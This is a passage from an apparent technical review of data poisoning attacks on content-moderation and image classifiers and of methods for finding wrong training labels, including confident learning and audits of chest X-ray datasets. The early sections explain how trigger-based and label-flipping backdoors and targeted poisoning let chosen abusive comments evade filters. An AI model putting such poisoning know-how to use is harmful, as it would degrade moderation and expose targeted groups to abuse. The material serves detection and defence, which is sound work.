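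FABLE was not tested both with and without a trigger, but a rival attack, Un-Fair Trojan, was. Un-Fair Trojan changes labels to match the group. Over the six combinations of data and classifier, its two variants differed by at most 2 points in accuracy and about half a point in the gap in flagged posts. Since the trigger made little difference to that attack, most of the damage from FABLE probably comes from the wrong labels too.

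It is unclear how many wrong labels this takes. Liang and colleagues varied the share of the minority's harmless training posts they poisoned from 10% to 100%. The fairness gaps grew with the share, while the loss of accuracy was largest between 10% and 50%. They do not report the share used for the main results or the number of posts in each group, so readers cannot calculate the flip rate within the group or across the whole training set.

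### Whether a platform would notice

Liang and colleagues conclude that FABLE is "both imperceptible and difficult to detect", but they ran no detection tests. They argue instead that human review is expensive and that a platform would have no reason to run a grammar checker over its training data unless it already suspected an attack.

Their results suggest that a platform with trustworthy test labels would quickly notice the attack. A fall in accuracy from 73.6% to 65.2% means about 280 more errors on the Jigsaw test set. In four of the six cases, the attacked classifier was less accurate than a program that never flags anything. This failure is much easier to notice than the one in the X-ray experiment.

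The triggers also leave traces in the training data. Rare, meaningless strings of letters generally did more harm as triggers than misspellings of a group's name, which could pass for typing errors. A string that appears almost only in posts labelled "abusive" would stand out in a simple count of the words under each label, but separate tests are needed to establish whether standard checks catch triggers in practice.

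A fairness gap alone would be weak evidence of poisoning. The clean classifiers already had gaps of 6.6 to 10.8 points on the tweets, and annotators' unintended racial bias can produce a gap without any attack. As with the under-20s in the X-ray experiment, a platform would learn more by comparing a group's results with its earlier ones. A sudden rise in false alarms after retraining on new data would be a good reason to have people re-label a sample of the posts that arrived since the last version.

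### Getting one comment past the filter

An attacker who wants only one comment to pass needs to change less of the classifier's behaviour. In *The perils of stealthy data poisoning attacks in misogynistic content moderation*, Enneifer, Baccini and colleagues (2025) tried to make classifiers accept specific misogynistic comments while judging everything else as before. They were concerned with moderating communities such as the incel movement, which promote violence offline as well.

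Earlier attacks of this kind planted trigger phrases, whereas Enneifer and colleagues relied on examples already in the training set. Each training example slightly changes the classifier's parameters, which moves the target comment's score up or down. TracIn estimates how much each example contributed. Examples that push the classifier away from the right answer for the target are called its "opponents". The attack adds opponents to the training set, either in their original form or as paraphrases.

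The attack can in principle poison the training data using only correctly labelled examples. Enneifer and colleagues describe adding examples, not changing labels, so a harmless comment would presumably keep its correct label of "not misogynistic". Some opponents may already be mislabelled, though. If an annotator marked a misogynistic comment as harmless, that example would push the classifier strongly in the direction the attacker wants, and copying it would multiply the annotator's error.

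Correct labels can do this because a classifier's score depends on the mix of similar examples. Suppose the training set contains 100 comments much like the target, 60 of them misogynistic and 40 harmless, all correctly labelled. A well-fitted classifier gives the target a score of about 0.6 and flags it. If someone duplicates 21 of the harmless comments, the misogynistic share falls to 60 out of 121, just under half, and the target passes. In a training set of 10,000 comments, those duplicates would make up about 0.2%.

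Enneifer and colleagues tested the attack on two data sets. They report that a small fraction of added examples may be enough to change the result for the target, while performance on other comments is virtually unaffected. They also report that the attack carries over from one model to another, which matters because an outsider rarely knows exactly which model a platform uses.

Poisoning aimed at one comment barely changes a classifier's overall scores, because one wrong answer has little effect on an average and the target comment may not be in the platform's test set. Fairness gaps are no better at revealing the attack, since they are averages too. The training data is a more promising place to look, because several near-copies of the same harmless comment would look odd. Paraphrases would be harder to spot, since people often make the same point in different words.

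The practical danger depends on why the attacker needs that particular comment. Somebody who only wants to insult people can usually get past the classifier by rewording or misspelling the insult, as Hosseini and colleagues did with Perspective. This takes seconds and requires no access to training data. Poisoning takes much more effort and has no effect until the platform trains a new version on the added examples. It would make most sense for a fixed text that many people will repost, such as a slogan.

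### Whether the attack works on any target

In the example with 100 similar comments, the attacker needed 21 copies because the classifier had only just flagged the target comment. If 95 of the 100 had been misogynistic, the attacker would have needed 91. The success rate of targeted poisoning therefore depends heavily on how firmly the classifier flagged the chosen comments before the attack.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, measured this dependence in image classification. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, and tried to make a network assign one test image to a wrong class of the attacker's choice. The poisoned training images were changed too slightly for a person to see and kept their correct labels, so this attack, like the one on misogyny classifiers, needs no mislabelled examples.

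Xu and colleagues first tried to make networks misclassify 100 pictures of planes as each of the nine other classes. They poisoned 1% of the training set and trained eight networks for each of the 900 combinations of picture and class. The average success rate was 79%, but few combinations were close to it. About 59% of combinations succeeded every time, while 17% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

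To predict which images would resist, they trained 100 networks on clean data and checked each network's answer for every test image after each of 40 passes through the data. An image's score is the share of those checks in which the answer was right:

EPA = (number of correct answers) / (100 × 40)

An image has an ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA) near 1 if the networks learned it early and never got it wrong again. Among the plane images, attacks on the 50 with the highest scores succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 94% for the 50 with the lowest.

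The difference was greatest when the attacker could poison only a few images. The next table gives success rates for pictures of dogs.

| Poisoned images, share of training set | Success, highest EPA | Success, lowest EPA |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 74% | 96% |
| 0.25% | 59% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 66% |

An attacker with 500 poisoned images can succeed against almost any dog image, but one with only 50 will usually fail if the target must be a particular, easily recognised dog. Averaging over random targets or testing only a few convenient ones would hide this.

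Part of the contrast is artificial, because clean networks already misclassify some of the low-scoring images most of the time. They classified one picture of a car correctly in fewer than 3% of the checks, and the attack on it "succeeded" 99% of the time. In a classifier with ten classes, the attacker still has to produce a specific wrong answer. A misogyny classifier has only two classes, so a comment that the clean classifier usually misses will usually get through without poisoning. For moderation, the relevant comments are those that the clean classifier flags always or most of the time.

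EPA also predicts attack success much less well outside the extremes. For 200 randomly chosen images of planes, its correlation with the success of the main attack was −0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. For another attack the correlation was −0.51. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training images each, EPA did not predict success consistently. For both wrong classes tested, the main attack worked less often on low-scoring images than on high-scoring ones. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of images per class. Many moderation data sets are not large either, so EPA might fail there for the same reason.

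These percentages all come from photographs, so they can't be applied to misogynistic comments. The general lesson probably still applies, because it follows from how far the target is from the cutoff. A comment built around a common slur resembles many training examples labelled "misogynistic", so it should be hard to protect from detection by poisoning. A comment in coded language that annotators find doubtful should be much easier to protect. Moderators already struggle with such comments, so the attack would often worsen an existing weakness.

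The attackers in the photograph experiments also had an advantage over outsiders because they knew the training data, the type of network and the training procedure. According to Xu and colleagues, attacks that have to use a stand-in for the real model do far worse. Enneifer and colleagues, however, found that their attack transferred between models. The two findings are compatible, since an attack can transfer and still lose much of its strength, and language models that share the same pretraining may resemble each other more than image networks trained from scratch do.

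This work is most useful to a platform as a way to find vulnerable comments in advance. The platform could train several versions of its classifier on the same data and list the comments whose classification changes between versions or training passes. Xu and colleagues propose a variant that needs no trusted label and measures the share of checks that gave the most common answer. A low share would be a reason to have a person judge the comment. A high confidence score from the finished classifier is not a safe substitute. Among images of planes that the finished network classified with more than 98% confidence, attacks succeeded 90% of the time on those whose classification had changed during training, against 47% on those whose classification had been stable.

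Differences between targets also affect attacks on groups. *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility* describes attacks meant to make a classifier fail on one subgroup. At first, an attack counted as successful only if the classifier got every case in the subgroup wrong. A few atypical cases then often determined how hard the whole subgroup was to poison, so the experimenters lowered the requirement to half of the cases. The lower threshold is also more relevant to moderation, because a classifier that removes half of all harmless posts about a minority has failed that minority, even if a few unusual posts still get through.

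## Finding wrong labels with cross-validation

Experimenters usually measure the damage from poisoning against labels they know to be correct. A hospital or platform that suspects its own data seldom has many such labels, but cross-validation needs only the suspect ones. A developer splits the data into parts called folds, trains a model on all but one, and uses it to predict the labels in the remaining fold. The developer repeats this until each fold has been left out once, so that every example has an out-of-fold prediction, meaning one from a model that did not train on it.

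Developers can use these predictions to score the whole data set, pick out individual labels to check, or compare the hospitals and annotators who supplied the labels.

### What the overall score can reveal

The cross-validation score is the share of examples whose out-of-fold prediction matches the given label. With two classes, a prediction can match in two ways: the model and the label are both right, or both are wrong. Suppose that a share r of all labels is flipped at random and that the models are right about the true state with probability a. If the models' mistakes have nothing to do with the flips, the apparent accuracy is

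a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r

A model with a true accuracy of 90% therefore appears to score 82% when 10% of labels are wrong.

The formula can't be run backwards without knowing r, because several combinations give the same score.

| Labels flipped at random, share of whole data set | True accuracy behind a score of 82% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 82.0% |
| 5% | 85.6% |
| 10% | 90.0% |
| 15% | 95.7% |
| 18% | 100.0% |

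A cross-validation score of 82% could result from a disease that is hard to see, too few examples, or wrong labels on nearly a fifth of the data. The score does put an upper limit on the rate of random label errors, since randomly flipping between 18% and 50% of the labels would push the score below 82% even for a perfect model.

Changes in the score are more informative than its level. Suppose a hospital adds a batch of new scans that makes up a tenth of the data, and the score falls from 90% to 88%. If the older scans still score 90%, the new ones must score 70%, which is what randomly flipping 25% of the batch's labels would produce. A developer who scored the batch separately would see the drop immediately, though new equipment or sicker patients could also explain it.

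A good cross-validation score is weak evidence that the labels are right. If wrong labels follow a pattern, the models learn it from the other folds and predict the same wrong labels in the held-out fold. Brodley and Friedl (1999), in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, warn that when one mechanism labelled all the data, high accuracy may only show that a method has fitted that mechanism's systematic errors. Wrong labels confined to a small group barely affect the score, whether or not the models learn them.

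### Flagging labels that the other folds contradict

A developer can also check each label that contradicts its out-of-fold prediction. Under the same assumptions, if 10% of 10,000 labels are flipped and the model is right 90% of the time, there will be 1,800 contradictions, and the label will be wrong in half of them. If only 1% of the labels are wrong, the model will contradict 90 wrong labels and 990 correct ones.

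Precision is the share of flagged labels that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong labels that are flagged. In this example, recall is 90% at both flip rates, but precision falls from 50% at the higher rate to 8% at the lower one. The model's own mistakes produce false flags even when the data are clean, so when fewer labels are wrong, a reviewer has to read more correct labels to find each wrong one.

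Brodley and Friedl tried to reduce the false flags by using three classifiers: a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a linear classifier. They made out-of-fold predictions with each, using four folds. A majority filter discards an example if at least two of the three predictions differ from its label, while a consensus filter discards it only if all three do.

They tested the filters on five data sets, none of them medical. For one, they trained on about 3,060 satellite observations labelled by type of land cover. They swapped labels at random, but only between types that an expert said people confuse, such as grassland and wooded grassland.

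| Planted wrong labels, share of whole training set | Filter | Labels flagged | Planted errors caught | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% (106 labels) | Majority | 569 | 101 | 18% | 95% |
| 3.5% (106 labels) | Consensus | 266 | 92 | 35% | 86% |
| 14.2% (435 labels) | Majority | 895 | 357 | 40% | 82% |
| 14.2% (435 labels) | Consensus | 446 | 253 | 57% | 58% |
| 29.4% (900 labels) | Majority | 1,195 | 568 | 48% | 63% |
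| 29.4% (900 labels) | Consensus | 525 | 304 | 58% | 34% |

The true precision is probably somewhat higher, because the original labels also contained mistakes and Brodley and Friedl counted only the ones they planted. The results are still consistent with the arithmetic. At the lowest flip rate, both filters caught most of the errors, and most of what they flagged was mislabelled. At the highest flip rate, the training folds were so corrupted that the consensus filter missed two-thirds of the errors.

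The consensus filter discards an example only when all three classifiers contradict its label. At the lowest flip rate, it still discarded 6% of the correct labels, while the nearest-neighbour classifier alone contradicted 18%. If the other two classifiers were about as error-prone and all three made their mistakes independently, they would all contradict only about 0.6% of the correct labels. But some examples are hard, and different classifiers tend to get the same ones wrong.

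Discarding good data did little harm in this experiment. With 14.2% of labels wrong, a nearest-neighbour classifier was 76.5% accurate without a filter and 85.0% after the majority filter. It was 87.3% accurate when no errors had been planted. Brodley and Friedl recommend the majority filter when data are plentiful and the consensus filter when they are scarce, as they often are in medical diagnosis.

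### Confident learning step by step

A plain contradiction treats a score of 0.51 like a score of 0.99. It also works badly when one class is rare, because a classifier may give low scores even to true members of that class. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, deal with this by setting a separate threshold for each class. Their method has five steps:

1. Use cross-validation to get an out-of-fold probability of every class for every example.
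2. For each class, average that class's probability over the examples that carry its label. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Assign each example to the class whose threshold its probability reaches. If it reaches more than one, choose the class with the highest probability, and if it reaches none, leave the example out.
4. Count the results in a table of given labels against likely labels, then scale each row up to the number of examples with that given label. The scaled table estimates how many labels of each kind are wrong.
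5. Rank the suspect examples, remove them, and train a new classifier on the rest, giving extra weight to classes that lost many examples.

The next table applies the first three steps to ten invented chest X-rays.

| Scan | Given label | Probability of pneumonia | Probability of healthy | Likely label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pneumonia | 0.75 | 0.25 | Pneumonia |
| B | Pneumonia | 0.55 | 0.45 | Pneumonia |
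| C | Pneumonia | 0.35 | 0.65 | Not counted |
| D | Pneumonia | 0.15 | 0.85 | **Healthy** |
| E | Healthy | 0.05 | 0.95 | Healthy |
| F | Healthy | 0.05 | 0.95 | Healthy |
| G | Healthy | 0.09 | 0.91 | Healthy |
| H | Healthy | 0.15 | 0.85 | Healthy |
| I | Healthy | 0.38 | 0.62 | Not counted |
| J | Healthy | 0.48 | 0.52 | **Pneumonia** |

The threshold for pneumonia is 0.45, the average of 0.75, 0.55, 0.35 and 0.15. The threshold for healthy is 0.80, the average of the last six values in the "healthy" column. Scan D is labelled pneumonia but reaches the healthy threshold, and scan J is labelled healthy but reaches the pneumonia threshold. Scans C and I reach neither threshold.

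| Given label | Likely pneumonia | Likely healthy | After scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia (4 scans) | 2 | 1 | 2.67 and 1.33 |
| Healthy (6 scans) | 1 | 4 | 1.2 and 4.8 |

The scaled counts off the diagonal are 1.33 and 1.2, so the method estimates that about 2.5 of the ten labels are wrong. The default version removes the two scans it found, D and J. To rank them, it subtracts the highest probability of any other class from the probability of the given label. This gives −0.70 for D and 0.04 for J, so a reviewer would look at D first.

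A simpler rule, which flags any label that contradicts the model's prediction at a threshold of 0.5, would have flagged C and D and kept J. If C is a faint but real pneumonia and J is a case that the annotator missed, that rule gets both wrong, while confident learning gets both right because it uses different thresholds. But confident learning would also have flagged C if the pneumonia had been so faint that the model gave it a probability of 0.15.

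Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the method finds all the wrong labels and no others. The predicted probabilities can be inaccurate, as long as the errors don't move them across a threshold. This is useful because neural networks are often overconfident.

### When the flips depend on more than the class

The proof also assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. Every pneumonia scan must be equally likely to be labelled "healthy", regardless of the patient's age or how faint the signs are. Northcutt and colleagues consider this reasonable for many data sets. The assumption is doubtful for medical labels, because annotators make more mistakes on faint cases, and an attacker has no reason to choose wrong labels that satisfy it.

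A classifier trained on correct labels might give clear pneumonia scans a score of 0.9. If someone flips half of all pneumonia labels at random, the score of every clear case drops to 0.45. The pneumonia threshold is an average of such scores, so it drops to about the same level, and many of the mislabelled scans still reach it.

If the flips instead hit only patients under 20, changing half of their pneumonia labels, as in one setting Kulkarni and colleagues tested, only those patients' scores drop to 0.45, and the adults' scores keep the threshold high. The young patients' scans reach neither threshold, so the method leaves their wrong labels in place.

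With more flips, confident learning can accept the wrong labels and flag the correct ones. If nine in ten of the young patients' pneumonia labels are flipped, a clear pneumonia case scores 0.09 for pneumonia and 0.91 for healthy. The healthy threshold in the example is 0.80, so the method accepts the nine wrong labels and flags the one that is still correct. Fitting the method separately to each group would let the threshold fall for young patients alone. This helps in the first situation, with fewer flips, but not when wrong labels outnumber correct ones.

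Using more folds doesn't solve the problem. The share of the group's labels that are wrong determines the score, and that share is about the same in each model's training data as in the full data set.

### How many wrong labels these methods find

Northcutt and colleagues tested how well confident learning detects wrong labels on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs used in several of the poisoning experiments. They changed labels at random at rates that depended on the class, so the errors satisfied the method's main assumption by design. With 20% of all labels wrong, the default version of the method had a precision of 67% to 70% and a recall of 86% to 88%. With 40% wrong, precision was 77% to 78% and recall was 84% to 91%.

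They also tried it on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, without planting errors. In a random sample of 500 flagged images, 58% had some problem. That figure includes photographs that show several objects or fit overlapping categories, so the share with plainly wrong labels must be lower.

The number of flags depends as much on the model as on the labels. In *Automated Cleanup of the ImageNet Dataset*, Kertész (2021) ran confident learning on the same 50,000 ImageNet images with ten different networks. The weakest network, which matched 56% of the given labels, led to 13,716 flags, while the strongest, which matched 81%, led to 4,658. If a hospital reports that confident learning found errors in 27% of its labels, the cause might just be a poor classifier.

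On medical images, confident learning had the opposite weakness from the one it had on CIFAR-10. In *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026), it favoured precision and missed many wrong labels, particularly when label noise had already degraded the classifier. The paper puts radiologists' day-to-day error rate at 3% to 5%. At such low rates, relatively few false flags are enough to reduce precision sharply, as *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) points out for a corruption rate of 10%. That paper argues that recall should still come first if experts review the flags, because a missed error usually does more harm than an unnecessary second look.

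Detection methods are hard to compare when each flags a different number of labels. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, avoid this problem by making every method flag exactly as many labels as are wrong. Each correct label flagged then means one wrong label missed, so precision and recall are equal. They score each method by the share of wrong labels it misses.

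The next table compares three methods. "Plain contradiction" and confident learning both use out-of-fold predictions. "Averaged training" trains one network on all the data, averages its predicted probabilities over every pass through the training set, and ranks examples by how much higher the average is for another class than for the given one.

| Data and errors | Wrong labels, share of training set | Missed by plain contradiction | Missed by confident learning | Missed by averaged training |
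|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, flips to any class | 20% | 9% | 24% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10, flips to one particular class | 20% | 33% | 23% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10, real mistakes by annotators | 9% | 30% | 52% | 23% |
| Fetal heart recordings, flips to any class | 20% | 41% | 41% | 31% |

The heart recordings are the only medical data in the benchmark. The training set contains 1,700 recordings, each with 21 measurements and a label from one of three classes. Of these labels, 340 were wrong. Confident learning flagged 340 labels, of which about 200 were wrong and about 140 were correct. The best method on these data, which groups examples by how the model's error on them changes during training, missed 21% of the wrong labels. Small medical data sets seem to be hard for all of these methods, though we can't conclude that from one data set with artificial errors.

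The real mistakes on CIFAR-10 are the most realistic test in the table. All three methods did worse on them than on the same photographs with labels flipped to any class, partly because the flip rate was lower. When Pickler and colleagues used a noisier set of labels for the same photographs, with 40% wrong, averaged training missed only 13% of the wrong labels. The benchmark includes no flip rate below 9%, so it doesn't directly measure performance at rates like the radiologists' 3% to 5%, let alone against a targeted attack on a fraction of a percent of the labels.

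Surprisingly, a network's predictions on its own training examples did better than cross-validation. A fully trained network may have memorised the wrong labels, but networks generally learn broad patterns before individual exceptions. Averaging the predictions over all training passes includes those from early passes, when the network still contradicted many of the wrong labels. This method also needs only one training run and uses all the data. Confident learning usually still needed out-of-fold predictions; without them, it missed 80% of the annotators' real mistakes.

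Confident learning is at some disadvantage when it has to flag a preset number of labels. However, on the image data, averaged training still missed fewer errors when Pickler and colleagues let confident learning determine the number. A hospital would also need to choose how many labels to flag, because it doesn't know how many are wrong.

### A pathology network that flags confident contradictions

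Rączkowska, Możejko and colleagues (2019), in *ARA*, report much better detection on medical images. They used 5,000 small images of tissue from colorectal cancer, cut from ten slides and divided equally among eight types of tissue. Their network, ARA-CNN, classifies each image 50 times, with a different random half of the units in certain layers switched off each time. It then averages the 50 sets of probabilities and calculates their entropy:

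H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over the eight types. H is near 0 when one type has almost all the probability and is highest when all eight are equally likely. The method flags a label if the network predicts a different type and H is low, meaning the network is confident. The cutoff depends on the expected share of wrong labels. If that share is 1%, an image's label can be flagged only if its H is among the lowest 1% for its class.

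The experimenters changed between 0.1% and about 90% of the training labels at random and gave the method the true percentage as an input. They report a sensitivity of 100% when 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% of labels were wrong, and never below 88.8%. But they calculated "sensitivity" as the number of wrong labels found divided by the number of images flagged, which is usually called precision. Their results show that nearly every flagged label was wrong, but don't measure how many wrong labels the method missed.

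The "specificity" reported for ARA-CNN is also unusual, because it measures the share of unflagged labels that are correct. It fell below 80% when around 20% of labels were wrong. A method that flagged nothing would score about 80% at that error rate, so ARA-CNN seems to have missed most of the errors. With 1% of labels wrong, flagging nothing would score 99%.

The strict cutoff makes this plausible. At the 1% level, about 45 of the 4,496 training images had wrong labels. The method considered only about 45 images, those the network was most certain about in each class, so it could not find wrong labels on any others. The network had apparently also trained on the images it was checking, so it may have memorised some of their labels.

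High precision is still useful because a pathologist with an hour to spare could start with the flagged labels, almost all of which would be wrong. Finding few errors this way would not show that the remaining labels were correct.

### Leaving out one hospital or annotator at a time

Random folds mix every source into every training set, which can hide a source with bad labels. The developer can instead make each hospital its own fold, training on all the other hospitals and checking the labels of the one left out.

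In an invented example, five hospitals each supply 2,000 scans, of which 400 clearly show pneumonia. A program extracts the labels from written reports, but it doesn't recognise one hospital's wording and labels 360 of that hospital's 400 pneumonia scans "healthy", which is 3.6% of the training set. A network trained on the other four hospitals' scans classifies about 95% of scans correctly.

X-rays often carry marks that identify the hospital or its equipment. With random folds, a network could use these marks to learn that scans from the hospital with the faulty labels are almost always labelled "healthy", even when the lungs look diseased. A network trained without that hospital's scans can't learn this. The table shows what each check would find at that hospital if the network made full use of such marks.

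| | Random folds | Hospital left out |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that match the prediction | 93% | 79% |
| Labels flagged | 136 | 424 |
| Wrong labels among those flagged (of 360) | 18 | 342 |

With random folds, the hospital looks almost normal, and 38 of its 40 remaining pneumonia labels are wrongly flagged as errors. When the hospital is left out of training, its score is 16 points lower than those of the other hospitals, and in most of the contradictions the label is "healthy" but the model predicts pneumonia.

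A low score doesn't prove the labels are wrong. A hospital may have older machines, younger patients or a stricter definition of pneumonia, and any of these can make a network trained elsewhere do worse. Checking whether the network mostly predicts pneumonia in scans labelled negative, or the reverse, helps narrow down the cause, but someone still has to look at a sample of the scans.

Annotators are harder to compare in this way. A text classifier usually can't tell who labelled a comment, so it is less able to learn one person's habits, and random folds already expose many of that person's errors. Leaving annotators out matters more if each one handles a separate topic or if one person labelled a large share of the data. Small samples also make annotators' scores less reliable. If a typical annotator matches the predictions 95% of the time, the score for one who labelled 100 comments has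 a standard error of about 2 points, so a score of 91% could be due to chance. Among 80 such annotators, about five would score 91% or lower by chance. Honest disagreement about what counts as hateful would widen the spread further.

The same logic applies to sources smaller than hospitals, so all images from one slide or one patient should go into the same fold. The tissue images in the ARA-CNN experiment came from only ten slides, and Rączkowska and colleagues note that a pathologist who labels a large region can accidentally include patches of a different tissue. Neighbouring patches from the same slide look alike and may have the same wrong label. If random folds separate them, a model trained on some of these patches can predict the same wrong label for the others, which makes the error harder to detect.

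Leaving sources out doesn't reveal an error that all of them share. If the program had misread every hospital's reports in the same way, each hospital's labels would match those of the other four. The method requires a reliable record of where each label came from, which many large public collections lack. An attacker who can spread wrong labels across several sources would also be harder to expose.

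### True cases that look like errors

Correct labels can also contradict the predictions of a network trained on the other folds. If the training data contains few examples of a rare form of a disease, correct labels for that form can look like errors. The nearest-neighbour correction of the breast-cancer records had the same problem.

One example is Brodley and Friedl's data on bush fires in Australia. The task was to grade each day from 1 (no fire) to 8 (a severe fire) using weather measurements. They ran the majority filter on the original labels, before deliberately adding any errors.

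| Grade | Days before filtering | Days left after filtering (average of ten runs) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no fire) | 2,481 | 2,095.5 |
| 2 | 373 | 23.7 |
| 3 | 273 | 16.2 |
| 4 | 174 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 101 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 35 | 1.9 |
| 7 | 9 | 0.0 |
| 8 (severe fire) | 7 | 0.1 |

The filter removed 95% of the days with fires and nearly all the worst ones. A classifier trained on the remaining days would rarely predict a fire. The filter still improved the decision tree's accuracy, because about 72% of days had no fire and predicting no fire every day is right that often. Brodley and Friedl suggest that the weather measurements could not distinguish the grades of fire or that people had graded the fires too subjectively. Either way, a contradiction between a prediction and a label was little evidence that the label was wrong.

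The same thing could happen with a rare disease. If a hospital deleted every flagged "ill" label and then judged the result by accuracy, it might mistake the removal of its most unusual patients from the training data for an improvement. Measuring recall on confirmed cases would reveal the damage.

Sarcasm is one of the difficult cases in text. Northcutt and colleagues applied confident learning to Amazon reviews, using a simple classifier that relies mainly on which words and short phrases occur. Most of the flagged labels they looked at seemed wrong, such as one-star ratings on glowing reviews. But the method also flagged a one-star review that read "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b" and suggested five stars. The rating was presumably right, and the classifier had failed to detect the sarcasm. A platform that automatically deleted such labels from its moderation data would lose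 some of the few examples that could help a classifier learn to recognise sarcastic abuse.

A better classifier would produce fewer of these false flags, but it can't tell a correctly labelled exception from an error when all it has to go on is that the label disagrees with its prediction. A radiologist can look for a CT scan or a later test result, and a moderator can read the rest of the conversation. The out-of-fold prediction doesn't use this information, so a flag is a better reason to review an example than to delete it.

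## Finding wrong labels by human review: chest X-rays

In human sampling, qualified people re-label a chosen part of the training data, and the developer compares their labels with the given ones. Large collections have too many images to check in full. For Google Research's *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels*, a program used written reports to label more than 560,000 images, while radiologists looked at about 37,000 images across two collections. The results of a review therefore depend on how many images the reviewers see and how those images are chosen.

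### An audit of two public collections

In 2020 the radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner published an audit of two X-ray collections. ChestX-ray14, the NIH collection that Jang and colleagues used, has 112,120 chest X-rays, and MURA has 40,561 X-rays of the arm and hand. He looked at about 700 of these images, fewer than one in 200. For most findings in ChestX-ray14, the precision of the label (the share of images with the label that really show the finding) was 10% to 30% lower than stated in the collection's documentation.

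MURA has only two labels, "normal" and "abnormal", and their quality varied with the patient's condition. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) report that 92% of the images with a fracture were labelled "abnormal", compared with only 60% of those with degenerative joint disease. They suspect that radiologists often don't report findings they consider unimportant.

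The same work suggests that a network trained on such data can learn to use signs of treatment to detect a disease. In a pneumothorax, air collects between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain. A radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a network trained on ChestX-ray14 and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain, although about 80% of those in the test set had one. The network had an AUC of 0.94 and a precision of 0.90 for cases with a drain, compared with 0.77 and 0.60 for cases without.

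The network had partly learned to recognise the treatment, so it did worst on the untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. The size of the gap is uncertain, because the overall AUC was 0.87 but should have been about 0.91 if both AUCs used the same X-rays without pneumothorax for comparison. Later work supports the finding itself. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports an AUC of 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without. In *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), networks were more confident of a pneumothorax when a drain was present, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax.

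Some of these labels were probably also wrong. According to *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), the 2020 audit found positive labels on images taken after treatment. But a correct label on an image with both a pneumothorax and a drain teaches the same shortcut. A reviewer comparing labels with images would approve it, and cross-validation wouldn't flag it, because the other folds contain drains too. The radiologist found the problem by looking at the network's errors, which is useful to do in addition to checking labels.

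### Why the choice of images matters

For *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025), two radiologists checked 120 images from each of two other public collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, with 20 images for each of six labels. The radiologists agreed with 52% and 59% of the MIMIC-CXR labels, and with 49% and 50% of the CheXpert labels.

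Taking 20 images per label gives a rare, unreliable label as much weight as a common, reliable one, so these results don't mean that about half of all labels in the collections are wrong. On MIMIC-CXR, the radiologists accepted 80% to 85% of the "no finding" labels but only 15% to 30% of the "lung cancer" labels. In the MIMIC-CXR images that Rafferty and colleagues used for their other experiments, "no finding" makes up 45% of the labels and "lung cancer" 4%. Weighting the six results by these shares raises the overall agreement to 69% and 73%.

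The results for single labels are also imprecise. With 20 images, an observed agreement of 85% is compatible with a true rate between about 64% and 95%. The figure for lung cancer may be low partly because the collections use the label "lung lesion", which Rafferty and colleagues treated as lung cancer.

They then checked the written reports for images where at least one radiologist had rejected the label. The report supported the radiologist in 61 cases from MIMIC-CXR and 64 from CheXpert, and supported the label in only 8 cases from MIMIC-CXR and 5 from CheXpert. (The paper's counts for MIMIC-CXR add up to 74, although it gives a total of 71.) Most of the errors therefore seem to come from the program that read the reports. In one example, it labelled an image "pneumonia" although the report ruled out any sign of it.

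Even a program that reads every report correctly will produce wrong labels if radiologists leave findings out of them. For *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth*, Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues (2026) had radiologists examine 2,160 MIMIC-CXR studies for an enlarged heart. The radiologists confirmed 1,080 cases, but the dataset's labels identified only 14 of them. In 1,011 of the 1,066 missed cases, the report did not mention an abnormal heart size, perhaps because the doctors were concerned with something more urgent.

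An audit of only the images labelled "enlarged heart" would have missed this problem. Of the 16 positive labels in the sample, 14 were right, and the two radiologists in the smaller audit accepted 80% and 95% of such labels. Checking positive labels measures precision, but a reviewer must also check images with negative labels to find missed cases.

The sample of 2,160 can't give the error rate for the whole collection, because Agudelo-Londoño and colleagues chose equal numbers of examinations with and without an enlarged heart. They found an enlarged heart in nearly half of the studies labelled "no finding", mainly because half of the sample had one. The radiologists had relabelled 14,200 examinations. If the 1,080 enlarged hearts in the sample were all those among the 14,200, the labels missed an enlarged heart in about 7.5% of examinations.

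Automatic labels can also be accurate. In *Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks*, they matched the consensus of three radiologists on 97% of 1,344 images from ChestX-ray14, though the comparison covered only whether each X-ray was abnormal. The error rate for one finding is a poor predictor of the rate for another, even within the same collection.

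### How many images to review

Suppose that a share p of the labels is wrong and a reviewer checks n images chosen at random. Each has a chance of 1 − p of being correctly labelled, so the chance that all n are correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong label, this must be no more than 0.05, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up. The formula assumes that the reviewer recognises every wrong label. If the reviewer recognises only a share s of them, p × s takes the place of p.

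| Wrong labels, share of all images | Images needed if the reviewer finds every error | If the reviewer finds 80% | If the reviewer finds 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 74 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 598 |
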